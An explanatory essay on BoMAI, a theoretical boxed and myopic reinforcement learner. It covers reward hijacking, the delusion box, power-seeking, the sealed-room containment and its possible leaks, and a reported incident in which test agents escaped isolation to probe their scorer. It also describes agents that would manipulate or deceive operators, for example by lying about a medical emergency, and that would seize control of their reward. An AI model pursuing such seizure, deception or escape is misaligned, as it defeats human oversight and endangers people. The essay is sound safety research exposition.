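# Can a reinforcement learner confined to rewards within a box be made to pursue its intended objective?

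## Why a reward maximiser may abandon its task

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. It does what its designers intend only as long as the intended behaviour is also the best way to earn reward. A capable enough program may earn more by taking control of whatever issues the reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a remedy called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. This is a theoretical design for an agent that learns from rewards and, after enough experience, gains nothing from power over the world outside the room where it runs. The algorithm would need far more computation than any real machine could supply, but it is defined exactly enough that its designers could prove things about it.

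### Rewards, policies and episodes

At each timestep, a reinforcement learner, or agent, outputs an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which in BoMAI's case is a number between 0 and 1. The action might be a chess move or a line of text, and the observation a camera image or a typed reply. A policy is a rule that determines the next action, or the probability of each possible action, from the history of actions, observations and rewards. The agent does not initially know how its actions affect its reward. It must learn this from experience, and it then picks the actions with the highest expected reward, which is the average of the possible total rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

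The designer chooses how far ahead the agent counts reward. An agent can add up reward over its whole lifetime, give later rewards less weight, or stop counting at a fixed point. BoMAI does the last of these. Its lifetime is divided into episodes of m timesteps, and it is "myopic" in the sense that it chooses each action only for the reward still to come in the current episode.

According to Cohen and colleagues, the hope behind reinforcement learning is that designers can construct a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction and write an algorithm that learns to maximise expected reward. The designers must also ensure that solving the task earns the agent more reward than anything else it could do. If they succeed, the same algorithm will work for every task, and a strong enough version would count as artificial general intelligence. But it is hard to ensure that the agent can't get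 more reward in some other way, and it gets harder as the agent becomes more capable.

### Bayesian learning and AIXI

To plan, an agent needs some hypothesis that predicts observations and rewards from past events and from its own actions. Such a hypothesis is a world-model. A Bayesian agent holds many world-models at once and gives each a prior weight, w(ν), before it has seen anything; the weights sum to 1. After a history h it revises them by Bayes' rule:

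w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P_ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · P_ν′(h)

Here P_ν(h) is the probability that world-model ν assigned to what actually happened, and the sum runs over all the world-models. Suppose an agent starts with equal weight on two models of a lever. Under the first model, the lever gives a reward nine times in ten, and under the second, half the time. Three rewards in a row have probability 0.729 under the first model and 0.125 under the second, so the first model's weight rises from 50% to about 85%.

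In 2000, Marcus Hutter, one of BoMAI's designers, took this idea to its limit with AIXI, an idealised agent whose world-models cover every world that a computer program could simulate. A program that is n bits long gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI discards programs that contradict its experience. To choose an action, it considers every way the world might respond and uses the remaining programs to weight each response. It calculates to the end of its horizon, assuming that its later actions will also be the best available.

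Nobody can run AIXI, because its sum over all programs is not computable. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called it a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm, though he also claimed that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an unlucky choice of prior can keep AIXI from ever settling on the best behaviour, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless treats AIXI as the upper bound on one formal measure of intelligence, the expected reward averaged over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks given more weight. AIXI remains the usual model of a learner with no limits on inference or planning, which makes it useful for studying what the unconstrained pursuit of reward leads to.

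### Taking hold of the reward

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain why AIXI may abandon its task. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about the world, including the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Because this hypothesis is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs as the agent gains experience. If some course of action would then let AIXI overpower the people around it, take over the key and keep control of it, AIXI will find and follow that course because it plans exhaustively. This can happen without any error in the program. Cohen and colleagues call the behaviour reward hijacking and regard it as correct for a reward maximiser. An older term for it is wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025)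 distinguishes it from the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the reward measures exactly what its designers built it to measure, but they built it badly. A better reward function fixes that problem but does not stop an agent that can tamper with the measurement.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already put a version of this argument into symbols. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's inputs and runs any program the agent hands it. With such a box the agent can replace every incoming reward by 1. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to there being a box, and let r̄ be the reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the charitable assumption that a world without a box would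 pay the full reward for honest work. Using the box therefore wins once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one, and an agent that earns 0.9 will do so by the time it is about 91% sure. Either may switch sooner. This assumes that the agent has explored enough to become that sure, and the problem of unlucky priors suggests that it may not have.

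That inequality does not depend on the length of the horizon. The box gives its reward in the same timestep, so even an agent that maximises only its next reward would use a box already within reach.

An agent that fed itself full reward and did nothing else would be useless but not obviously dangerous. The danger arises when the environment can rewrite the agent's code, which Ring and Orseau also consider. They take a simplified case in which the code is either intact or replaced by a trivial program that always sets the reward to 0. An optimal agent with a delusion box then receives full reward at exactly those steps when its code is intact, so it behaves identically to an agent whose only task is to survive. This result is limited to the special case and to an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. But it is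 plausible that, in general, an agent that has secured its reward would have nothing left to do except protect it.

Ring and Orseau also tried agents with other aims. An agent with a fixed goal defined by its observations uses the box, as does one that tries to predict its inputs. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, since it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. They concluded that a knowledge-seeker might be the best basis for a general intelligence, although it is hard to see how anyone would give such an agent a task of their choosing.

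### The argument of 2022 and a reply

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne generalised the worry in a 2022 *AI Magazine* article, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward". They explained the argument briefly for general readers in The Conversation, in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. Cohen went through the assumptions one at a time in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

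In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The box is always right, which removes the usual difficulty of writing down what people want. But the agent's experience fits two world-models equally well. On the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box. On the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent works to make the camera see a 1 for as long as possible. It can always take further precautions against asteroids or meddling humans, and each one uses energy that people need too.

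Cohen listed six assumptions behind this story:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will test a hypothesis when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. The agent has enough freedom of action that some plan would give it control of its reward.
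6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions get the agent as far as the piece of paper, and the last two get it past human resistance. Cohen does not treat them as certain. He said an agent that only plays chess would probably violate the assumption about bias, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that judges the game, so the agent would never test the difference. He also said he had designed an agent that does not plan in the way the argument requires. And he doubted that a middling agent would behave like this, because people would notice a clumsy attempt and switch the agent off, which makes the attempt a poor way to earn reward.

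The assumption that tests sacrifice little reward matters most for BoMAI. If an agent cares about only a few future rewards, an experiment uses up a large share of them, and a long effort to secure the camera would bring reward too late to count. Cohen agreed that a sufficiently myopic agent should not behave as the paper describes. But a short horizon helps only where seizing the reward takes longer than the horizon, as the delusion box illustrates, so BoMAI also needs physical confinement.

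The best reply to this argument is that trained agents do not pursue reward. Fin, one of the podcast's hosts, put it to Cohen, citing Alex Turner's forum post "Reward is not the optimization target". During training, designers use reward to decide which versions of a program to keep or strengthen, but the program need never represent it. Fin compared this to a breeder who picks the best-performing dog from each litter. After many generations the dogs perform very well, though none has ever worked for a treat. If training works like that, it could produce an agent that pursues the task, or something that happens to accompany the task, and has no interest in the reward channel.

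Cohen gave two answers to the objection that a reinforcement learner may not be trying to get reward. First, an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what counts as success in each, so it must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. His argument needs "reward" to mean only an observation of this kind, which the agent can interfere with. Second, a program that collects reward far better than any person is unlikely to be doing so without trying. The first answer seems sound for agents that must discover their goals as they go. It has less force for an agent whose goal was settled in training, and Cohen allowed that a narrowly trained system could end up in effect just wanting to win at chess. The second answer is a presumption that experiments on trained systems could overturn. The objection fails for AIXI and BoMAI,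 because both algorithms by definition search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. It becomes serious only when someone tries to apply a lesson from these idealised agents to trained ones.

### BoMAI as an exception

One approach is to have the agent maximise something other than reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent treat reward as evidence about an underlying utility function and constrained its actions so that it gains nothing by corrupting that evidence. Bill Hibbard, replying to Ring and Orseau in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, defined utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its inputs, which works only if the model is accurate. BoMAI still maximises only reward, but its designers changed the circumstances in which it does so.

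Cohen and colleagues present their result as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, which goes back to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work. They summarise the thesis as saying that an agent with a goal, whatever that goal is, is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. In a reward maximiser, this takes the form of reward hijacking. BoMAI is supposed to be an exception because its actions cannot affect the outside world until an operator leaves the sealed room. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed, so outside influence would come too late to increase them.

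The claim that the agent is "unambitious" means only that no particular effect on the outside world helps it get the reward it is after. The agent is indifferent to such effects, so it does not try to avoid them, and nothing forbids it from causing them. The claim does not cover what the agent may do inside the room. It also holds only in the limit, after the agent has learned enough. The agent plans with its world-model, and a mistaken world-model may predict rewards for outside events that the real room would never deliver.

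The proposal developed over about two years, much of it in public. It draws on the "Oracle AI" that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed in 2012, a confined system that only answers questions. Early in 2019 Cohen posted a first version on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, in a post now titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He offered prize money for good comments and paid out $365 in eight prizes. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens whose predictions are accurate and whose description is short. The researcher Paul Christiano won $90 for an objection to the prior over world-models. Dai won another $20 for objecting to "benign", Cohen's original term for the agent, on the grounds that such an agent would still hack the operator's mind to get full reward if it could. By May 2019 the title used "unambitious"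 instead. Cohen explained that he suspected the agent was benign throughout its life but had proved only that it was asymptotically unambitious. The version published in 2020 at AAAI, a leading conference on artificial intelligence, had an entirely new prior and no longer needed the "amnesia antechamber" of earlier drafts. A longer version followed in 2021 in the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Information Theory*, with thanks to Dai, Christiano and Tom Everitt.

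The dispute over "benign" matters because whether such a learner pursues its intended objective depends on three questions: whether it earns as much reward as a person would, whether it lacks aims outside the room, and whether high reward means that it did the intended task. A good answer to one does not guarantee the others. On the argument above, AIXI would earn enough reward but have outside aims. A learner that persuaded its operator to give high marks for bad work could earn enough reward and have no outside aims, yet leave the task undone. BoMAI's designers offer different levels of support on each question. They prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, provided that the truth is among its initial hypotheses. Their proof that it becomes unambitious needs a further assumption about how much memory different world-models require, which they examined with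 an experiment. Cohen claimed only an informal argument for the step from these results to doing the intended task.

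## How the sealed room and the episode remove reasons to act outside

BoMAI's indifference to the outside world depends on the room as much as on its short horizon.

### The room and its rules

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door, and a human operator sits in the room with it. At each timestep, BoMAI displays a text of limited length on a screen. The operator reads it, types a short reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside. Its operating system is formally verified, meaning that programmers have proved mathematically that the code meets its specification.

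Cohen and colleagues include a human operator to widen the range of tasks, not to make the system safer. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises a good argument or a promising research plan. If anything, the operator makes the system less safe, because he will eventually leave the room with whatever he has read.

To leave, the operator presses a button, and the computer completes the episode before the door opens. It does this by giving BoMAI a reward of 0 and an empty observation for each remaining timestep. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. Episodes also have a time limit, because timesteps count exchanges rather than minutes, and an operator who stopped typing could otherwise keep an episode open forever.

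BoMAI's remaining rewards have to be set to 0 before the door opens, because otherwise events outside could affect them. Any fixed number would prevent this, but 0 also means that BoMAI does best when the operator stays. If the number were 1, BoMAI would do best by getting him to leave at once, and it would be useless.

This has a drawback, which Wei Dai pointed out in the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. BoMAI would tell him that he doesn't, even if he does, because an operator who rushes to hospital gives no more reward. Dai was discussing an early version, but the published one has the same door rule. Someone in the thread suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode. Cohen agreed that this would work and that entering the reward could end the episode.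 BoMAI would then gain nothing by prolonging the conversation.

### Control incentives

Cohen and colleagues draw the setup as a causal diagram. Each action, observation and reward is a node, as are the states of the room and the outside world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second, and a node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Once the values of a node's parents are known, only the nodes it goes on to affect can give further information about it.

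Take an action in episode 12. The operator reads the text, so the action changes the state of the room, which in turn determines the next observation and reward and carries over to later timesteps. When the episode ends, the operator goes out and may act on what he has read. When he or another operator comes back, the outside world affects the room, and through it the rewards of episode 13. The only route through the outside world is therefore:

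action in episode 12 → room → outside world → room → reward in episode 13

No route runs from an action in episode 12, through the outside world, to a reward in episode 12.

A learner has a control incentive on some part of the world if influencing that part can get it more of the reward it is maximising. This requires a path of arrows in the diagram from its actions, through that part, to that reward. In episode 12 BoMAI maximises only the rewards of episode 12, so it has no control incentive on the outside world. It does have one on the operator, who is part of the room. Cohen and colleagues say that any power BoMAI would seek is limited to the box. The idea comes from work on such diagrams by Tom Everitt and others, who earlier called it an "actionable intervention incentive".

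The protection holds even if BoMAI knows about the outside world. Cohen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists without observing it directly, since operators return from their breaks knowing new things. The protection also holds even if outside events can affect the room. An earthquake might spoil an episode, but BoMAI could not cause or prevent one before the episode ended.

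In the diagram, the outside world can still affect an episode in one way, through the operator's fears about it. BoMAI might threaten him with a disaster unless he gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator's own actions after he left the room, so he could prevent the disaster by doing nothing.

The diagram also describes the true situation, which BoMAI still has to learn.

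### A long horizon and a short one

The horizon strongly affects whether a learner has reason to seize control of its reward. In an example with invented numbers, a learner with no room around it maximizes its total reward over 1,000 timesteps. Honest work earns 0.8 per timestep, or 800 in total. The learner could instead spend 100 timesteps earning nothing while trying to seize control. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and then collects 1 per timestep for the remaining 900. If it fails, it gets nothing more. The attempt has an expected value of 0.9 × 900 = 810, so the learner prefers it to honest work.

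More generally, let H be the horizon, c the number of timesteps the attempt takes, p its probability of success and r the reward per timestep for honest work. The attempt is better when p(H − c) > rH. If p is greater than r, this means

H > pc / (p − r).

With the numbers above, a learner with a horizon shorter than 900 timesteps does better by working honestly, because a successful takeover would not have time to make up for the reward lost in attempting it.

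Suppose the learner is now in BoMAI's room, with an episode of ten timesteps in which honest work earns 8. Any plan that needs something to happen outside during the episode must first get the operator to open the door. If he opens it after the third timestep, BoMAI has earned 2.4 and receives 0 for the other seven, so its total is 2.4. Even full marks for the first three timesteps would bring the total only to 3. The total would be the same even if the plan gave BoMAI control of every computer on Earth.

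BoMAI could instead work honestly and also plant an idea that the operator will act on after the episode ends normally. It earns 8 with or without the idea, and the algorithm breaks such ties arbitrarily, so harm outside could still occur as a side effect.

This comparison changes two things at once, the horizon and the room, and neither would be enough alone.

Without the room, a ten-timestep horizon would still make an attempt that needs 100 timesteps hopeless. But if a more capable learner could seize its reward in one timestep with probability 0.99, the attempt would be worth 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, against 8 for honest work. As with the delusion box, the short horizon does not help against a fast enough method, and more capable learners would presumably be faster. Cohen gave an example of this in the forum thread when a commenter asked about "AI safety via debate", a proposal in which two AI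 systems argue before a human judge. The reward depends only on who wins the debate, so the debaters are myopic in much the same way as BoMAI. Yet Cohen thought either debater would have an incentive to get the judge to create another artificial agent, which would take over, replace the judge and decide the debate in that debater's favour. The commenter suggested putting the debaters and the judge in a room where opening the door ends the debate. Cohen thought this might work, but he did not know how to prove it without the additional machinery his design had at the time.

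If the room stays but the learner counts reward across episodes, it expects a hundred episodes of ten timesteps each, so honest work is again worth 800. In the first episode, it can earn its usual 8 while wording its answers so that the operator, once outside, will start something that gives the learner control of its later rewards. If this works with probability 0.9, the plan is worth 8 + 0.9 × 990 = 899. Even if the learner had the door opened early and lost 5.6 in the first episode, it would still expect about 893 overall. The room therefore only delays the takeover by one episode.

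In a sealed room, an episode of 1,000 timesteps gives BoMAI no more reason to act outside than an episode of ten, because opening the door ends the rewards in either case. The argument depends on the learner's horizon ending before the door opens, not on the episode being short. Dai did see a benefit in limiting the number and length of exchanges, but he was thinking of what BoMAI might do to the operator.

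### Whether the room would hold

All of this assumes that nothing gets out while the door is shut. Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The computer is built into the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot take the machine apart, since BoMAI might otherwise persuade him to alter its rewards by hand. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room, which would kill the operator, though they think his job would still be much safer than a coal miner's.

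The design rests on three physical assumptions:

1. Information can travel only through vibrations in matter, moving pieces of matter, light and gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with only his body and clothes. This puts a modest limit on the energy he has for sending a signal.
3. He cannot control his emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

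Given these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues argue that engineers could keep the information escaping in one episode below a chosen number of bits. Vibration is the hardest channel to close, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. They propose damping the vibrations in that support and masking the rest with random noise, though they do not work out the engineering rigorously. They dismiss more exotic channels. For example, the operator could in theory signal by blocking neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

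The result is a very small leak, whereas the causal diagram allows none. It is hard to see what BoMAI could achieve with a few bits that nobody is trying to detect, but the argument from the diagram applies only to a perfect seal. The assumptions also describe a room containing little besides a person and his clothes. Cohen suggested in the thread that BoMAI could do automatically marked tasks, such as designing proteins for a machine to make and measure. The machine would add much more equipment to the room, and he acknowledged that the example raised the question of the seal again.

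One commenter in the thread objected to an early sketch of the room, and the published design is close enough to that sketch for the objections to apply to it too. The engineering objections were that, besides the operator, the room needs a computer, a power supply, fresh air and cooling, any of which might offer a way out. Cohen replied that he would put all the equipment inside the outer vacuum, limit the computer's power draw, and cool the room with ice on the floor.

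The commenter's other objection was harder to answer. People can prove only that escape is impossible under some theory of physics, and a superintelligent system is quite likely to understand physics better than they do. An unknown signal also wouldn't need anyone to receive it if it could move matter. The commenter concluded that a system that would be unsafe with unlimited power is simply unsafe, and that people should not try to outsmart it with a box.

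Cohen accepted the point about proof but thought it extremely likely that a person or computer with a limited supply of energy has no undiscovered way of sending information. If scientists found one, the operators could shut BoMAI down or rebuild the room. He admitted that if BoMAI found one first, people outside could not detect the signals, because they would not know such signals existed.

Cohen seems right that new physics is a remote risk. BoMAI has no instruments, so it would have to discover an unknown physical effect from what operators type, then produce it using only its own computer or an operator who follows its text. An ordinary fault, such as a bad seal or a wiring mistake, seems much more likely.

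Either kind of failure could give BoMAI back its motive, because the agent's harmlessness depends on the room. Cohen wrote that BoMAI lacks goals outside the room "if and only if the box is secure". The same commenter treated the wish to escape and the ability to escape as separate, arguing that a system that does not want to get out needs no secure box, and that a system that cannot get out does not need to be safe. But if BoMAI came to believe that some hidden channel would let it seize full reward in one timestep, with the door still shut and a 99% chance of success, the sum from the previous section would apply again, 8.91 against 8, and it would have a reason to try. Its short horizon would rule out only plans that take longer than the episode.

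In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested in supposedly isolated environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, covered the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, they went outside for the sake of a score inside the test, and a horizon that ended with the test would not have removed that motive.

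### Cooperation between episodes

Even in a perfectly sealed room, BoMAI might pursue long-term goals if it could cooperate with itself across episodes. A commenter in the thread asked whether BoMAI in episode 117 might trade rewards with BoMAI in episodes 116 and 118.

Suppose that in every episode BoMAI could give up 1 unit of reward to add 3 to the next episode's total. If it always did so, every episode after the first would have a net gain of 2. The same algorithm runs each time, so BoMAI in episode 117 might reason that if it makes the sacrifice, its predecessor will have done so too. Decision theorists call such a trade "acausal" because each side benefits when the other makes the same choice, although neither choice causes the other.

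Cohen replied that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, meaning that it considers only what its actions cause. By episode 117, the gift from episode 116 has either arrived or not, and BoMAI can't change that. It keeps the reward because giving a gift of its own would lower its reward by 1, while the 3 units would go to episode 118.

This follows from the published algorithm as well as from the early one. At timestep j of episode i, BoMAI maximises

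V = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) ],

where r(i, j) is the reward at that timestep, m is the number of timesteps in the episode, numbered from 0, and E is the average that BoMAI's most probable world-model predicts, given the history so far. Rewards from other episodes do not appear in the sum. The world-model, for its part, takes BoMAI's actions as inputs and predicts what follows from them. It does not treat an action as a clue to what the same algorithm chose elsewhere. Cohen contrasted this with an updateless decision theorist, which chooses a whole policy at the start and allows for the possibility that other agents can simulate that policy and respond to it. For such an agent, the choice of policy can have effects that do not pass through any of its actions. BoMAI's planning assumes that there are no such effects.

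The commenter was not fully satisfied, because a causal decision theorist may see an advantage in creating agents that reason differently. According to another comment, BoMAI would need the operator to build such an agent. He could not do so without leaving the room, which would end the episode.

A variant of the worry involves copies instead of trades. If episode 117 starts badly, BoMAI might write something that leads people to rerun it many times later, with high rewards in most of the runs. If BoMAI cannot tell which run it is in, more good runs make it more likely that it is in one of them. Cohen first replied that episode 117 occurs only once in any of BoMAI's world-models. When pressed, he conceded that someone could construct a world-model in which BoMAI's reward is the one given to a randomly chosen copy. Experience would refute that model if two copies ever received different observations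 or rewards. The operator must also leave the room before anyone can make the copies, so the plan resembles one to have someone tamper with the computer's record of the rewards after the episode is over. Causal reasoning alone does not rule out either plan, because a causal reasoner that believed such a world-model would act on it.

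## How the learner comes to earn as much reward as a person

To help BoMAI find out what earns reward, Cohen and colleagues let a person act in its place whenever it expects to learn enough from watching. They prove that BoMAI comes to match this person's reward while the person acts in its place less and less often.

### What happens in an episode

At the start of every episode, BoMAI does the following:

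1. It revises the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule, using everything that has happened so far.
2. It selects the most probable world-model.
3. It calculates an exploration probability and makes a random draw with that probability.
4. If the draw comes out as "explore", a human mentor chooses every action in the episode.
5. Otherwise BoMAI works out which policy has the highest expected reward for the episode, according to the selected world-model, and follows it to the end.

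The mentor and the operator are different people. The mentor writes the texts in BoMAI's place, and the operator replies and gives rewards as usual.

AIXI plans with a weighted average of all its world-models, whereas BoMAI plans with only one, which can make it less careful. Suppose three world-models have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The first predicts a reward of 0.8 for a long answer, and the other two predict 0.2. All three predict 0.7 for a short answer. The long answer's average predicted reward is 0.44, so AIXI would give the short one. BoMAI considers only the first model and gives the long one. But using a single model makes the safety argument easier, because only that model has to be harmless, while an average always gives some weight to harmful models.

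BoMAI also holds hypotheses about which policy the mentor is following, each with a prior weight. It revises these weights only after exploratory episodes, because it observes the mentor's actions only in those episodes.

### When the mentor takes over

The exploration probability for an episode is

p = min(1, η · IG)

where η is a positive constant that the designers choose, and IG is the expected information gain, the amount that BoMAI expects its beliefs to change if the mentor leads the episode. To calculate the gain from one possible episode, let w be the weight of a hypothesis before it and w′ the weight after it. The gain is the sum of w′ · log(w′/w) over all hypotheses, where each hypothesis pairs a world-model with a mentor policy. IG is the average of this gain over all the ways BoMAI thinks the episode could go.

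In the earlier lever example, one model gives a reward nine times in ten and the other half the time. BoMAI gives each model a weight of 50% and is certain that the mentor will pull the lever once, so it expects a reward with probability 0.7. A reward would raise the first model's weight to 64%, an information gain of 0.06 bits, and no reward would lower it to 17%, a gain of 0.35 bits. The expected gain is 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.147 bits. With η = 1, the mentor therefore has about a 15% chance of leading the episode. Once BoMAI is 99% sure of the first model, the expected gain is only 0.007 bits and the mentor's chance of leading is below 1%.

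Randomness alone does not raise the exploration probability. If both models predict that a coin lands heads half the time, BoMAI learns nothing from watching it. BoMAI also does not call on the mentor to settle a question that the mentor's behaviour would not answer. If it is sure that the mentor never touches the lever, its uncertainty about the lever adds nothing to IG.

Exploring at random with a probability that shrinks over time would be simpler, but it fails in general environments, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at timestep t may miss an event that occurs only at exponentially growing intervals. If the probability shrinks more slowly, the agent might still miss even rarer events. An agent that explores according to what it expects to learn can respond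 whenever the opportunity appears.

### Why a person does the exploring

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an earlier design, BayesExp, that uses the same measure of information to direct its own exploration. BayesExp starts exploring, acting to learn as much as it can, whenever the most information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero.

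Such agents aim at asymptotic optimality. In the strong form, the agent's expected reward in every computable environment approaches the best that any policy could get from the agent's current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that this aim is dangerous. Their theorem says that if the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. They consider an advanced agent in the real world incapacitated if it can't destroy itself.

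The proof relies on the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose an agent has tried some course of action five times in a situation that keeps recurring. Some computable environment is identical to the real one so far, but gives maximal reward forever after a sixth attempt. An agent that never makes the sixth attempt would fall short in that environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to a seventh attempt, and so on without end. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 1 in 23,000.

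One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An agent in BoMAI's position that tried everything would show the operator every possible text, including those that would harm him or lead him to do harm after he left.

An agent can avoid this outcome by exploring only when the expected reward justifies it, but then it may give up too soon. In one example, a Bayesian agent can choose between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one that might start giving 1 at some unknown time, or never. The agent discounts future reward by 10% per timestep. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises its expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at timestep 100, another attempt would be worth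 less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the action is about to start giving the higher reward.

As a compromise, an agent can learn what a mentor knows about earning reward without testing things the mentor knows to avoid. Cohen, Catt and Hutter built an agent called Mentee this way, with an exploration rule much like BoMAI's but a longer horizon. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid that contained walls, reward dispensers and traps. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every later timestep. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor, and more than BayesExp and two other exploring agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. The mentor chose only about 7% of Mentee's moves.

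The result shows that the principle can work, though the test favoured it. Mentee's hypotheses covered every possible content of each square and included the mentor's actual policy, and a mentor that wanders at random is not hard to beat. Human guidance has also helped in much harder games. Cohen and colleagues point out that the first expert-level programs for Go and StarCraft learned partly from human play.

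The mentor makes only the exploration safe. When BoMAI chooses its own actions, its world-model may wrongly predict a high reward for an action that no mentor would take, and BoMAI will then take it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge the same problem in Mentee.

Other designs use a mentor differently. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent plans with pessimistic estimates, which discourage it from taking unfamiliar risks. It is more likely to hand over control when there is a greater chance that the mentor could earn much more. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent follows one of several trusted mentors at random times, less often as it goes on. It avoids changes that risk a massive loss because it has little left to gain. Unlike BoMAI's algorithm, both designs make the agent's own decisions more cautious.

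### How much help BoMAI needs

The first of BoMAI's four intelligence theorems limits how much the agent explores. It states that the expected value of the sum p(0)² + p(1)² + p(2)² + … is finite, where p(i) is the probability that the agent explores in episode i. The proof has three steps.

The first step relates exploration to learning. By definition, p is at most η · IG, so p² is at most η · p · IG. Here p · IG is the chance that the mentor leads the episode times what BoMAI would then expect to learn. This is at most what BoMAI expects to learn from the episode overall, since BoMAI can also learn when it acts for itself.

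The second step limits the total amount of learning. The amount BoMAI learns from an episode is an average of log(w′/w). When these logarithms are added over many episodes, the intermediate weights cancel, and the total for each hypothesis is the logarithm of the ratio of its final weight to its prior weight. A weight cannot exceed 1, so this total is at most log(1/w), where w is now the prior weight. The average of log(1/w) under the prior is the prior's entropy, Ent(w), which measures BoMAI's initial uncertainty. The expected sum of squares under BoMAI's prior is therefore at most η · Ent(w).

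The third step moves from BoMAI's expectations to what actually happens. BoMAI's expectation is an average over all its hypotheses, one of which is the truth. Let μ be the true world-model and h the mentor's true policy. Their combined prior weight is w(μ) · w(h), and since no term in the average is negative, the true expectation multiplied by this weight cannot exceed the whole average. Dividing by the weight gives

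E[ p(0)² + p(1)² + … ] ≤ η · Ent(w) / ( w(μ) · w(h) ).

Suppose, for example, that η is 1, the entropy is 50 bits, and the true world and the true mentor policy each have a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The bound is then 50 × 2⁴⁰, or about 5.5 × 10¹³, so the mentor could lead every one of the first 55 trillion episodes. At one episode a minute, this would take about a hundred million years. BoMAI might need far less help, because the third step allows for the worst case, in which all the exploration that BoMAI expects across its hypotheses happens in the true world. But the bound guarantees nothing on a human timescale, and it grows quickly as the prior weights shrink. If both weights were 2⁻³⁰, it would be about a million times larger.

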